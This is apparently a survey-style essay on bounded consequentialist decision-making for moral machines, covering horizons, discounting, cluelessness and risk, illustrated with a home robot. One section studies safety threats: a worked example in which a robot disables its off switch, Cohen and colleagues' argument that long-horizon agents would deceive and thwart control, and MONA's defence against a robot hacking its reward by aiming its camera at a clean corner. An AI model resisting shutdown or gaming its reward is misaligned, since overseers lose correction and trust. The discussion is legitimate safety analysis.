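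Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results support this conclusion for a machine that must always find the optimum in any environment. They apply much less to a robot that works in one flat and needs a good decision rather than the best one, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still have many easy cases. Stenseke suggests looking for limits on actions, horizons and probabilities that make consequentialist decisions tractable, and then measuring how close those decisions come to the optimum. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues for developing moral machines "bottom-up", with close attention to the human practices they will work in.

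Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* that a machine with learned moral principles is not a moral agent because nobody can guarantee that it will always reach a decision. He bases this on Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. His thought experiment is a military drone that might never settle on an action. A search over a fixed number of steps, with finitely many actions and outcomes, avoids this problem. It has finitely many futures to score, so it stops as long as each simulated step does. Turing's theorem also doesn't prevent a designer from proving that one particular program stops. The more realistic danger for a drone or a care robot is that the search finishes too late for the machine to act.

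### Storing decisions as rules

An agent that meets the same situation repeatedly can save its decision and skip the search next time. Stenseke and Balkenius tested the idea with three simple algorithms:

- One tries every available action once, records how good the consequence was, and afterwards compares all the recorded values each time the situation comes up.
- Another takes any action it already knows to have a positive value, and tries something new only if it finds none.
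- The last explores like the first but then saves the best action as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y".

Each of the three algorithms ran for 300 decisions in simulated environments with ten situations. Consequences had random values between −40 and +40, and computation was measured in machine operations. All three algorithms levelled off after about 100 decisions. The exploring algorithm reached the best available values. The one that accepted any positive value was much faster but got worse results. The rule-storing algorithm reached the optimum with one twentieth of the operations the exploring algorithm used.

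The experiment tests single choices, in which each action has one consequence value and leads to no further situation. There is therefore no horizon, and the factor of twenty can't be applied to planning. A planning agent with a fixed end point would also need a separate decision rule for each number of steps left.

The algorithms also learned by carrying out the actions, and Stenseke and Balkenius recommend full exploration only where no action has a devastating consequence. A planner could fill its rule book from simulations instead, but it would still have to detect when a rule is out of date, for instance because the resident now uses a walking frame.

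### How much a short horizon can miss

With a discount factor below 1, a designer can calculate the most that the ignored steps could contribute. Let Umax be the largest moral utility of any step in absolute value. If every step from H onwards had that value, the missing part would be

$$\sum_{t=H}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}U_{\max}=\frac{\gamma^{H}\,U_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

For Umax = 10, this gives:

| γ | Most that H = 10 can miss | Smallest H that misses less than 1 |
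|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.9 | about 35 | 44 |
| 0.99 | about 904 | 688 |

When the discount factor γ is 1, there is no bound. Heavier discounting makes a shorter horizon adequate, but this does not justify heavy discounting if the agent ought to care about later harm.

The error can favour either action in a comparison. At γ = 0.9 and H = 10, one action's missing value might be −35 and the other's +35, so only a lead of more than 70 guarantees that the steps beyond the horizon can't reverse the choice. This is a worst case, and a smaller lead will usually be safe because in most homes nothing worth +10 or −10 happens at every step for ever.

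The computation needed for a stricter guarantee depends on the method. With five actions available at each of 44 steps, there are about 6 × 10³⁰ possible sequences, too many for any computer to compare. If the problem has 1,000 states and three outcomes per action, backward induction needs only 660,000 calculations.

### A repair that takes three steps

The bound applies to a plan that the agent makes once. With a moving window, like the e-puck robot's 10-second look-ahead, the agent corrects outdated predictions but still sees no further ahead.

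In this example, a shelf bracket is working loose above the resident's bed. The shelf will fall on her at the end of step 5 unless the robot has repaired the bracket by then. Each of the three repair steps scores −1, the fall scores −40, and doing nothing scores 0. The robot plans with H = 2 and γ = 1.

| Robot plans before | Steps it scores | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 and 2 | No fall; repairing only costs effort |
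| Step 2 | 2 and 3 | The same |
| Step 3 | 3 and 4 | The same, though this is the last chance to start |
| Step 4 | 4 and 5 | The shelf will fall, and the repair can't finish in time |

Before step 4, starting the repair gives a total of −1 − 1 − 40 = −42, while doing nothing gives −40. The robot therefore does not repair the bracket, even though it has detected the danger. With H = 3, it would have compared −3 for repairing with −40 for doing nothing before step 3, and started the repair in time.

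The horizon, H, has to be at least as long as the slowest preventive action the robot may need. A designer can choose H by listing the likely harms, estimating how long each takes to prevent, and adding a margin for delays to the longest estimate.

A moving window can postpone something worthwhile forever. Fitting a grab rail might take three steps at −1 each and then be worth +2 at every later step. The job totals −1 over four steps and +1 over five. A robot with H = 4 will decline it every day, because the figures are the same in each new window.

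### Ways to compensate for a short horizon

The most direct remedy is a terminal value, an estimate V̂ of the moral utility that lies beyond the horizon:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\gamma^{H}\hat V(s_H)$$

For the shelf, the designer might set the terminal value at −30 for a loose bracket, −20 after one step of repair, −10 after two steps, and 0 once the bracket is repaired. Before step 1, with H = 2, two steps of repair now total −1 − 1 − 10 = −12, against −30 for doing nothing, so the robot starts straight away. The intermediate values are essential because, if every unrepaired bracket had a value of −30, two steps of work would total −32 and the robot would do nothing.

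An accurate terminal value considerably reduces the error. If V̂ is never wrong by more than 5, then at γ = 0.9 and H = 10 the error in a total is at most 1.7 rather than 35. If V̂ were exact, a horizon of one step would be enough. Accurate estimates are hard to obtain, however. They may come from the agent's past experience, a slower calculation done in advance, or a person's judgement. If the estimate omits a long-term harm, the agent ignores that harm however carefully it plans the steps before the horizon.

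The agent can also limit deeper searches to the sequences where harm seems close. With five actions available at each step, a full six-step search covers 15,625 sequences. If the robot searches three steps (125 sequences), finds that four of them end in a state with a warning sign, and extends only those by three more steps, it adds 500 sequences, for 625 in all. This works when there are early signs of danger, as with a pan left on a lit stove, but a bracket that looks sound until it gives way would not trigger the deeper search.

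Another option is to treat "repair the bracket" as one long action, so that the whole job and its result fit inside a short horizon. The robot then has to decide separately when to interrupt the job, for example if the resident calls for help halfway through.

An agent that follows stored rules does not need to search ahead at all. *Bounded Morality* models virtue ethics, which emphasises stable dispositions of character, as an agent with no look-ahead (H = 0) that acts from a policy it learned earlier. This suits emergencies, when there is no time to compare futures, but the policy can fail in a context unlike those in which it was learned.

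### Following more people or looking further ahead

All these remedies assume that the agent's model contains the people and options that matter. Adding them has a cost too. *Bounded Morality*, by Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, measures "breadth" (b) as the number of individuals or groups the agent tells apart plus the number of direct influences between them, and "depth" as the horizon H. The proposed cost of a decision is

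$$\text{cost}=\alpha b+\beta b H^{p}$$

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. The first term covers representing the situation and the second covers reasoning about it. With a fixed budget, the longest affordable horizon shrinks roughly in proportion to b^(−1/p).

Five people who all influence one another have ten links between them, so b = 15. Ten such people have 45 links, so b = 55. If p = 1 and representation takes little computation, an agent that can look 11 steps ahead for the five can look only 3 steps ahead for the ten.

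The size of this effect depends on the formula for computing cost, which Kanwal and colleagues chose partly to set aside the worst case of searching through sequences. If the agent had to compare every sequence of actions, with five available at each step, computation would grow as b × 5^H. Looking further ahead would then add more computation than including more people, and moving from five people to ten would shorten the horizon by less than one step.

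The content-moderation example shows why looking further ahead can't make up for missing breadth. Over an unlimited horizon, sanctioning only the two extremists scores −0.634, and sanctioning the connecting user as well scores −0.955. At H = 2 the platform sanctions all three, which lowers its score by about 0.32. It loses the same amount if its model lumps the extremists and the connecting user into one group, because it must then treat all three alike however far ahead it looks.

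The example is a small model with hand-picked numbers and a single decision at the start. The platform predicts perfectly, so the only drawback of looking further ahead is the extra computing time. For an agent with an imperfect model, a longer horizon may add more error than information.

Kanwal and colleagues treat ethical theories as different ways of using the same limited computing time. Utilitarianism uses it to consider many people, and contractualism to follow the consequences for a few. Care ethics, which centres on particular relationships, uses it to model one person's close surroundings in detail. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures, and many defenders of the theories would reject the premise, since someone who thinks lying is wrong needn't regard the rule against it as a way to save computing time. The account does explain how two agents with the same values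 can disagree if one considers more people and the other looks further ahead.

### Short horizons as a safety measure

Designers tolerate the drawbacks of a short horizon because looking further ahead takes more computation. Some AI safety researchers see an advantage in a short horizon, because an agent that plans far ahead may find reasons to escape human control.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that what they call long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, whether or not they were trained by reinforcement learning. Testing is unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They therefore propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The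 measures they discuss include mandatory reporting and production controls.

Summing utility over a longer horizon can give a robot an incentive to disable its off switch. Suppose a robot scores +1 for every step it works, and its owner will switch it off after step 10. Disabling the switch takes three steps, during which the robot scores nothing. Over a horizon of H steps, with H at least 10, the robot's total is 10 if it leaves the switch alone and H − 3 if it disables it, so disabling the switch gives a higher total only if H is 14 or more. The +1 might represent a real benefit to the resident, so a robot with moral aims can have the same incentive.

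A moving window lowers the horizon length at which the robot disables the switch. With H = 7, the robot leaves the switch alone at first. Just before step 8, its window covers steps 8 to 14. It could work for the three steps left before it is switched off, worth 3, or use them to disable the switch and then work through steps 11 to 14, worth 4. It therefore disables the switch. If disabling took one step and the owner were about to switch the robot off after the next step, H = 3 would be enough. A short horizon rules out schemes that take a long time to benefit the robot, but not quick ones.

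Cohen and colleagues make an argument about incentives, but they don't establish how often real agents would act on them. Their proposal also depends on deciding which agents are "sufficiently capable", and a ban would cover useful as well as dangerous long-term planning.

*MONA* (2025) takes a less restrictive approach, which keeps the foresight but moves it from the agent's optimisation to a human or other overseer. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In training, the agent maximises only the reward for its present action, made up of two parts:

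$$r = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. Rewards from later steps never count towards an earlier action. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes a series of actions that earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

A cleaning robot could do this if it earned +1 whenever a camera showed a clean floor. Turning the camera towards a spotless corner would earn it nothing at that step and +1 at each of the next nine. If actually cleaning earned only 5 over the same ten steps, ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the trick. Under MONA, the nine later rewards do not count towards the action, so it earns 0 plus the overseer's approval, which will be low if the overseer sees no good purpose in it. An agent trained this way also has no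 reason to learn strategies the overseer cannot follow, since they bring no extra approval and are likely to have drawbacks.

The approval acts as a terminal value set by someone else, so it can also get the robot to start repairing the loose bracket. An overseer who knows that the shelf is dangerous can approve the first step of the repair, and the robot will take it even though its own optimisation extends no further than that step.

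Under *MONA*, the robot may still cheat within a single step, for instance by pulling a rug over a stain, which earns +1 immediately. *MONA* treats single-step cheating as easier to address, which is plausible when the overseer can inspect the action and its result together. The overseer's foresight also limits what the agent learns. If the overseer misses a delayed harm, the agent has no incentive to avoid it, and if the overseer doesn't see the point of a good long-term plan, the agent won't learn it. Rating every action takes much more work than rating a finished job.

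*Position* (2025) argues that regulation should be based on the sequences of actions that AI agents carry out autonomously. The length of such a sequence differs from H, and limiting one would not limit the other. A robot with H = 3 that replans after every step can act alone for a year, while a planner with H = 1,000 may have to ask a person before every move.

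## Whether an agent may ignore or discount later consequences

A short horizon can save computing time and may make an agent safer, but neither advantage shows that the consequences beyond the horizon don't matter. Since act consequentialism counts all consequences, an agent that considers only the next H steps needs some reason to think that later effects would not reverse its choice.

G. E. Moore set out this problem in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He wrote that nobody who weighs effects rationally relies on a forecast of more than a few centuries, and that people usually think they have acted rationally if they secure a balance of good over some years, months or days. Moore thought this was rational only if later consequences will not generally reverse that balance. He argued that unless this assumption can be justified, nobody can claim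 that one action is even probably right and another wrong.

Some philosophers have tried to justify ignoring or discounting later consequences by arguing that these fade or cancel out. Others argue that an agent with limited knowledge does best with a limited decision procedure.

### Whether later effects fade

Moore tentatively suggested that an action's effects fade because the further an event lies from a choice, the more it depends on circumstances that are the same whatever the agent chose. He thought that after a hundred years, most actions have made no great difference for good or bad. He hoped that a study of how effects wear off might prove this, but he offered no proof. He nevertheless assumed that an action with better effects as far ahead as anyone can foresee generally has better effects overall.

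Smart, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. He saw that the comparison doesn't always hold. If Adam and Eve decide whether to have children, they choose between the end of humanity and an endless line of descendants, and the difference doesn't shrink with time. An ordinary couple needn't worry about people thousands of years away, because ecological limits will determine population size. If this couple has no descendants, other people will presumably have more. Smart found it plausible to assume that consequences fade like ripples, but admitted he did not know how to prove it.

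Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the effects of a small act can grow over time. If somebody stops to help an old lady across the road, both of them reach later points in their journeys at slightly different times and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is almost certain to change which sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child lives a different life and has different descendants, and Greaves expects the number of people whose identity depends on the original act to grow with each generation. A home robot that holds up a visitor for a minute could start the same process.

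Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, revives Moore's idea for a world in which many events happen by genuine chance. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack before a fair shuffle doesn't change the probability of drawing any particular card afterwards. Similarly, chance events over many generations may shuffle history, so that an act changes who is born but hardly changes the probability of a genocide.

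Shiller measures an act's influence by its "probability shift", which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Tossing a coin so that it lands heads 60% of the time instead of 50% produces a shift of 0.1. If buying one brand of cereal raised the probability of a genocide that would kill a million people by 0.02, the purchase would cause 20,000 expected deaths. With a shift of 10⁻²⁰, it would cause a hundred-trillionth of an expected death.

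This argument requires chance to be part of the laws of nature, since ignorance about a deterministic world isn't enough. It also assumes that the futures an act leaves open resemble a random sample of all the futures that were open before. That is plausible for buying cereal, but much less so for an act intended to steer the future, such as founding an institution. So even if Shiller is right, fading can justify a horizon only for routine actions.

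### Lenman's cluelessness argument

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued against consequentialism on the grounds that the effects of actions persist. In his story, which Shiller quotes, a bandit destroys a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim, he spares a pregnant woman, an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. By consequentialist standards, perhaps he should not have spared her, although nobody at the time could have known this.

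MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) reconstruct the general argument. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Actions that affect who will exist normally have vast effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the morally most important actions affect who will exist, and a great many trivial actions help to cause actions that do.
3. The foreseeable consequences of all these actions are therefore a tiny part of their actual consequences.
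4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, we can therefore hardly ever tell whether such an act is right.
6. Hitler's starting the Holocaust was such an act, so if consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether it was wrong.
7. But we can tell that it was wrong.
8. Consequentialism is therefore false.

Step 4 is open to challenge. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that the standard makes sense. Suppose you helped the old lady instead of going to the pub. Comparing the two acts requires a fact about everything that would have happened if you had gone to the pub. But if somebody had then tossed a fair coin, it is true neither that it would have landed heads nor that it would have landed tails. The same problem arises for every later conception of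 a child. As possible repairs, Hájek considers counting only short-term consequences described in no great detail, using objective probabilities, and using subjective ones. An agent that maximises expected moral utility already works with probabilities, so it doesn't need to know what would actually have happened.

Another approach is to narrow what counts as a consequence. The philosopher Elinor Mason finds it very odd to define rightness by effects centuries ahead, even though our actions do cause them. According to the MIT notes, a coincidence or somebody else's voluntary act often breaks a causal chain in ordinary speech. Hitler's crimes would then not be consequences of the bandit's mercy. This limit would suit a robot poorly, though, because a robot that leaves the front door open should count the risk of a burglar walking in, even though the burglar acts voluntarily.

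### Whether later effects cancel

The claim that later effects cancel could mean that the good and bad ones will actually add up to about zero. Greaves rejects this using the mathematics of random walks. Suppose that helping the old lady is worth +1, and that it also has 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each as likely to be +1 as −1. The sum of n such effects is on average about √(2n/π) away from zero, which here is about 80, and the chance that helping turns out better overall is only about 50.4%. Cowen also warns in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006) that we can't count on most such effects cancelling out.

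The effects do cancel in expectation, though. Each of the 10,000 has an expected value of zero, so helping has an expected value exactly 1 higher than not helping, however many effects there are.

*Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future* (Norcross, 1990) uses this reasoning to defend acting on foreseeable consequences alone. In one example, a dictator lets you decide whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. A coin is tossed for each of two other prisoners, Jones and Wilson, but you will not learn the results. A prisoner whose coin lands heads shares Smith's fate, and one whose coin lands tails gets the opposite fate.

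| Coins for Jones and Wilson | Lives saved if you choose life for Smith | Lives saved if you choose death for Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 3 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 2 | 1 |
| Tails, heads | 2 | 1 |
| Tails, tails | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

Choosing life for Smith has a one-in-four chance of saving fewer people, but it is clearly the right choice on the information you have. Norcross thinks it is just as clear if seven million other prisoners' lives depend on coin tosses in the same way. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, similarly argues that unseen high stakes don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. Smith's life is worth as much as it would be if no other lives were at risk.

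The coins fix the probabilities in Norcross's example, but the agent has to assume the probabilities for the effects of helping an old lady. Lenman objected that this assumption relies on the principle of indifference, under which an agent assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when its evidence favours none of them. The principle leads to contradictions when applied without limits. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover is a single colour. The probability of red is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if you divide them into ten colours.

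Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Doctors and scientists depend on some version of it whenever they interpret a medical trial without favouring a result in advance. The symmetry is particularly clear in the old lady's case, because for every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction in general. Mason's *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that the principle has no independent defence, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality as a whole.

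### Later effects that are not symmetrical

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cluelessness, the agent has some reasons to think the unforeseeable effects of one act will tend to be substantially better and other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The standard estimate of its benefits counts deaths averted among children under five. But saving children also affects population size, through the children they later have and through changes in the birth rate. These effects may be larger than the benefit to the child, and there are reasonable arguments both that they are good and that they are bad. She thinks such inconclusive arguments clearly don't require an agent to give each side a probability of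 one half.

A home robot faces a smaller version of the problem when it decides whether to do all the housework. Doing it prevents some falls, but the resident may lose strength if she moves less. Suppose that doing the housework is better by 2 within the horizon, and that its later effects are worth +3 under one defensible model and −5 under another. The totals are then +5 and −3. A robot that counts later effects as zero gets +2 and does the housework, which is the choice the first model supports, without any evidence that the first model is more accurate.

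Greaves explores the idea that in such cases an agent should use a set of probability functions rather than a single one. If the functions disagree about which act is better, a liberal rule permits both acts and a restrictive rule permits neither. Greaves thinks a third rule, under which it is indeterminate which act is permissible, best captures the discomfort of such choices. She notes that everyday decisions, such as which job to accept, have the same structure but rarely paralyse anyone, so she leaves open how serious the problem is.

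Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that exact symmetry is rare even in simple cases. For example, helping an old lady makes it more likely that the helper will later befriend her or fall in love with her son. He therefore calls a case simple if there is no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of either act to be substantially better than those of the other.

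He also connects the two kinds of case with a distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes. A switch is an insensitive cause because it turns on a lamp under a wide range of conditions. A delay on the pavement is a sensitive cause because it leads to the birth of a particular child only if countless other details are exactly right. Complex cluelessness typically arises when the agent has reason to suspect an insensitive cause. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

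Even if Greaves's argument works, it doesn't justify a horizon fixed by time alone. Under it, an agent may leave out an effect, regardless of when it would occur, if the agent has no reason to link it with one action more than another. If a drug damages the kidneys after ten years, that effect is late but predictable, so the argument doesn't justify ignoring it. Greaves counts even a very unlikely effect as foreseeable if the choice changes its probability in a definite way.

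Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily resolve complex cluelessness either. According to Friederich, Greaves later suggested choosing actions mainly for their expected long-term effects. Friederich replies that attempts to shape the far future are prone to backfire because their results are inherently hard to predict.

### A bounded procedure for an unbounded standard

A horizon might also be defensible as part of an agent's method for choosing acts (its decision procedure) rather than as part of the standard that makes an act right. Cloos used this distinction to defend his Utilibot. Smart (1956) treated moral rules similarly, as rules of thumb that an agent must break if doing so has better consequences in total. On this view, whether an act is right depends on all its consequences, and the agent looks H steps ahead because doing so gets the best results.

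A short look-ahead can do better than a longer one. Suppose that mopping is better than waiting by 2 within the horizon and that their later effects are equal, but the robot's forecast of those effects adds an error of +5 or −5 to the difference, with equal probability. If the robot uses this forecast, it calculates a difference of −3 half the time and wrongly waits, whereas it would choose correctly every time if it ignored the forecast.

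Lenman objects that somebody has to know which procedure gets the best results. If this means the best actual results over all time, designers are as clueless about procedures as about single actions. The MIT notes answer that being largely clueless is different from being completely clueless, and that expected consequences may be a better standard of rightness, not just a useful method. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) adds a statistical argument that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we don't know most of the distant consequences of any one action.

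The defence therefore works only if designers compare procedures by their expected results, which means relying on symmetry for everything they can't foresee. Some short horizons will fail that comparison. The two-step horizon of the robot that let a shelf fall on the resident fails it, because the designer could have foreseen the fall.

### Discounting for risk and discounting for time

An agent that discounts may foresee a later harm and still give it less weight. One possible reason is that the harm might never occur. Another is pure time preference, meaning that the agent gives an outcome less weight simply because it comes later.

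Discounting for the chance that an outcome never occurs is ordinary expected utility. Suppose an action's effects have a 1% chance of ending at every step, for instance because the resident moves away. The probability that they last t steps is 0.99ᵗ, so a benefit of U at that point has an expected value of 0.99ᵗU. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives the benefit the same weight, which is about 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100.

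The designer has to check whether the transition probabilities already include this 1% risk per step. If they do, adding γ = 0.99 counts it twice, and the weight after 50 steps is 0.37 instead of 0.61. A single γ also applies the same risk to every outcome, even though a scar may last for life and a clean floor for only a day.

The calculation also changes if the risk is uncertain. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50% chance that the effects never end and a 50% chance that they have a 2% risk of ending at each step. The average risk is 1% per step, but the expected weight after 500 steps is just over 0.5, because there is a 50% chance that the effects never end. Discounting at the average risk (γ = 0.99) would give a weight of less than 0.007.

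### The case against pure time preference

Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, the time at which people live can't affect the value of their happiness. He made an exception for the greater uncertainty of effects on later generations, which is a matter of probability rather than time. Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and attributed it to a weak imagination.

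An example illustrates their objection. At γ = 0.95 a year, a death in 50 years has a weight of about 0.077 relative to a death today. Twelve such deaths have a total weight of 0.92, so the agent would rather prevent one death now. Thirteen are almost exactly equal to one death now, and fourteen have a weight of 1.08, so the agent would prevent the fourteen instead. At a distance of 100 years, it takes 169 deaths to outweigh one today. At 450 years, the deaths of eight billion people would count for less than one death today.

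In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued that people should apply each of the usual reasons for discounting directly instead of turning it into a yearly rate. None of these reasons makes a death matter less just because it happens later. If a later effect is less likely, the agent should give it a lower probability. If later people will be richer, an extra pound will do them less good, so the agent should give it a lower score. Money invested today earns a return, which is a reason to discount later money but not later pain.

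Some defend time preference by arguing that people have special obligations to those close to them. Parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, so perhaps each generation owes more to the next than to remote ones. Cowen and Parfit accepted that such ties could justify giving some priority to nearer generations, but not giving later people a weight that keeps shrinking towards zero or seriously harming them. A home robot has even less reason to discount on this ground, because the resident who will be in pain in ten years is the same person to whom it has special obligations now.

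Another reply is that giving all times equal weight demands too much sacrifice. Suppose people can give up 1 unit of well-being now to gain 0.01 in every later year. Without discounting, the total gain exceeds the 1 unit given up after 100 years, so an agent that looks far enough ahead always favours the sacrifice. If each generation gets the same offer, each must give up 1 unit. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, all the later gains are worth only 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19, so the agent declines. Ramsey acknowledged that his undiscounted model required much more saving than people would normally suggest. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1999 that morality may allow people to give some priority to themselves and their own generation.

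Cowen and Parfit responded that this supports a limit on how much people must sacrifice, rather than a lower value for later lives. Discounting is a poor substitute for such a limit. If the yearly gain were 0.1, its discounted total would still be 1.9 at γ = 0.95, and the agent would still demand the sacrifice. Discounting also permits an agent to cause a large harm later for a small benefit now, even when avoiding the harm would require very little sacrifice. A designer could instead cap what the robot may take from any one person and leave γ at 1.

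Time preference is easier to defend when it belongs to the person affected. If the resident would rather have dessert today than healthier teeth in ten years, a robot that respects her preferences will give less weight to the future health of her teeth. But her preference covers only her own life, so it doesn't justify discounting harm to anyone else.

Designers also set γ below 1 to keep total utility finite over an unlimited horizon. That is a mathematical reason rather than a moral one, and discounting isn't the only way to get a finite total. Ramsey instead added up how far each moment fell short of the best attainable level of well-being, which gives a finite total if society approaches that level fast enough.

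### A sharp cut-off or a gradual discount

With one-year steps, a sharp cut-off at H = 20 and an unlimited horizon with γ = 0.95 both give a total weight of 20. The cut-off spreads that weight equally over the first 20 years, while discounting spreads it over all future years, with each year weighted 5% less than the one before.

| Years of delay | Weight with H = 20 | Weight with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
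| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.006 |

Unlike discounting, the cut-off treats everyone affected within the horizon impartially, but it ignores everyone affected later. Delaying a death from year 19 to year 20 removes all of its weight under the cut-off but only 5% under discounting, so an agent with a cut-off has a much stronger incentive to delay a harm by that one year.

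A cut-off can also make an agent reverse its decisions. Suppose the robot can sign a contract that gives the resident +1 at step 5 and −10 at step 12. With a moving window of ten steps, it signs at step 0 because the loss is outside the window. By step 3, the loss is inside the window, and the robot would accept a small loss to cancel the contract, even though it has learned nothing new about the terms.

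With a constant discount factor, this reversal doesn't happen, because the weights of the gain and the loss rise by the same factor as their dates come closer. At γ = 0.9, the loss counts 4.8 times as much as the gain, so the robot never wants to sign. At γ = 0.7, the loss counts 0.82 times as much, so the robot signs and has no reason to cancel before the gain arrives.

A sharp cut-off suits an agent whose predictions are good up to a certain point and useless afterwards. If predictions get worse gradually, a gradual discount makes more sense. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of breaking the link between action and outcome, after which every outcome is equally likely whatever the agent did. The expected difference between two actions is then multiplied by 0.95 at each step, as with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. This discount reflects the agent's loss of influence over the outcome and gives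 later people no less value. Such a discount doesn't suit effects that build up steadily, such as kidney damage from a daily drug, which may be easier to predict over ten years than over a week.

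## Uncertain outcomes and the case against expected utility alone

Maximising expected moral utility involves a moral choice, because it treats a small harm that is certain and a small chance of a large harm as equally bad whenever the expected harm is the same.

Suppose the home robot is helping the resident down an icy path. She can wear an uncomfortable support belt, which scores −1 for certain, or go without it and run a 1% risk of a fall that scores −100. Both options average −1. The robot is risk-neutral, meaning it judges options only by their average score, so it has no preference. Many people would choose the belt without making any mistake in arithmetic. They are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a somewhat worse average to avoid the worst outcome.

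One defence of averaging is that if the robot makes thousands of such choices, the total harm will probably be close to the sum of the averages. This argument works for many small, independent risks, but not for a harm that ends the series, because a resident who dies on the first walk has no later walks to make up for it.

Another defence is that the scores can already include an attitude to risk. A designer could ask the resident for the highest risk of falling she would accept to avoid wearing the belt. If her answer is 0.5%, a fall scores −200, and wearing the belt then has the better average score, which matches her preference. But the −200 measures her caution as well as how bad a fall is. A designer who scores the fall at −100 for the injury alone, and then averages, has assumed that she is risk-neutral.

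### Two hours without insulin

Kolker and colleagues built their 2025 planner partly because they think maximising expected utility can give disagreeable results when outcomes are uncertain. Their test case is the Lost Insulin, a dilemma from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but Hal doesn't have her permission to enter her house and take it.

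Hal's next delivery is two hours away, so the horizon is two one-hour steps. In each hour he waits, he dies with probability 0.6. If he takes Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Each death scores −10.

| Policy | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
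| Steal at once | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −5 |
| Wait an hour, then steal | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.04 | −8 |
| Wait both hours | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 | −8.4 |

Kolker and colleagues give the total for stealing immediately, and the other two totals can be calculated from their probabilities. Backward induction also favours stealing at both times. With one hour left, stealing scores −5 and waiting scores −6. With two hours left, stealing scores −5, while waiting scores −8 even if Hal steals in the second hour.

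Other rules for handling risk can reverse this choice:

| Rule | Steal at once | Wait both hours | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −5 | −8.4 | Steal |
| Worst possible outcome | −20 | −10 | Wait |
| Average of the worst 60% of cases | −8.3 | −10 | Steal |
| Average of the worst 40% of cases | −12.5 | −10 | Wait |
| Average after squaring each total harm | −70 | −84 | Steal |
| Average after cubing each total harm | −1,100 | −840 | Wait |

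The worst-case rule ignores how likely the outcomes are. Under this rule, Hal should wait because two deaths are worse than one, although waiting raises his own risk of dying from 25% to 84%. In a home, almost every action has some conceivable fatal outcome, so a robot following this rule would often rank all its options equally.

Averaging only the worst cases takes some account of probability, but the designer has to decide what share of cases to include. In this example, Hal's choice changes at exactly 50%. Raising harms to a power makes large losses count for more than in proportion to their size. Hal's choice then changes at a power of about 2.43, so squaring and cubing give different answers, and it is hard to see what would justify one over the other. Under any rule that leads Hal to wait, he accepts an average of 0.84 deaths instead of 0.5 to avoid a 10% chance that both people die.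 Squaring or cubing also complicates planning, because the power applies to the total harm of a whole history, so the state has to record the harm so far.

Rules about duties have a similar problem. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version of the method for single decisions. It draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that forbidding every action with any chance of breaking a rule would be too restrictive. A designer could forbid only actions whose chance of a violation exceeds some limit, but would have to choose the limit. If the limit rises with the benefits of the action, the rule starts to resemble utilitarianism.

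### Considerations, theories and ranks

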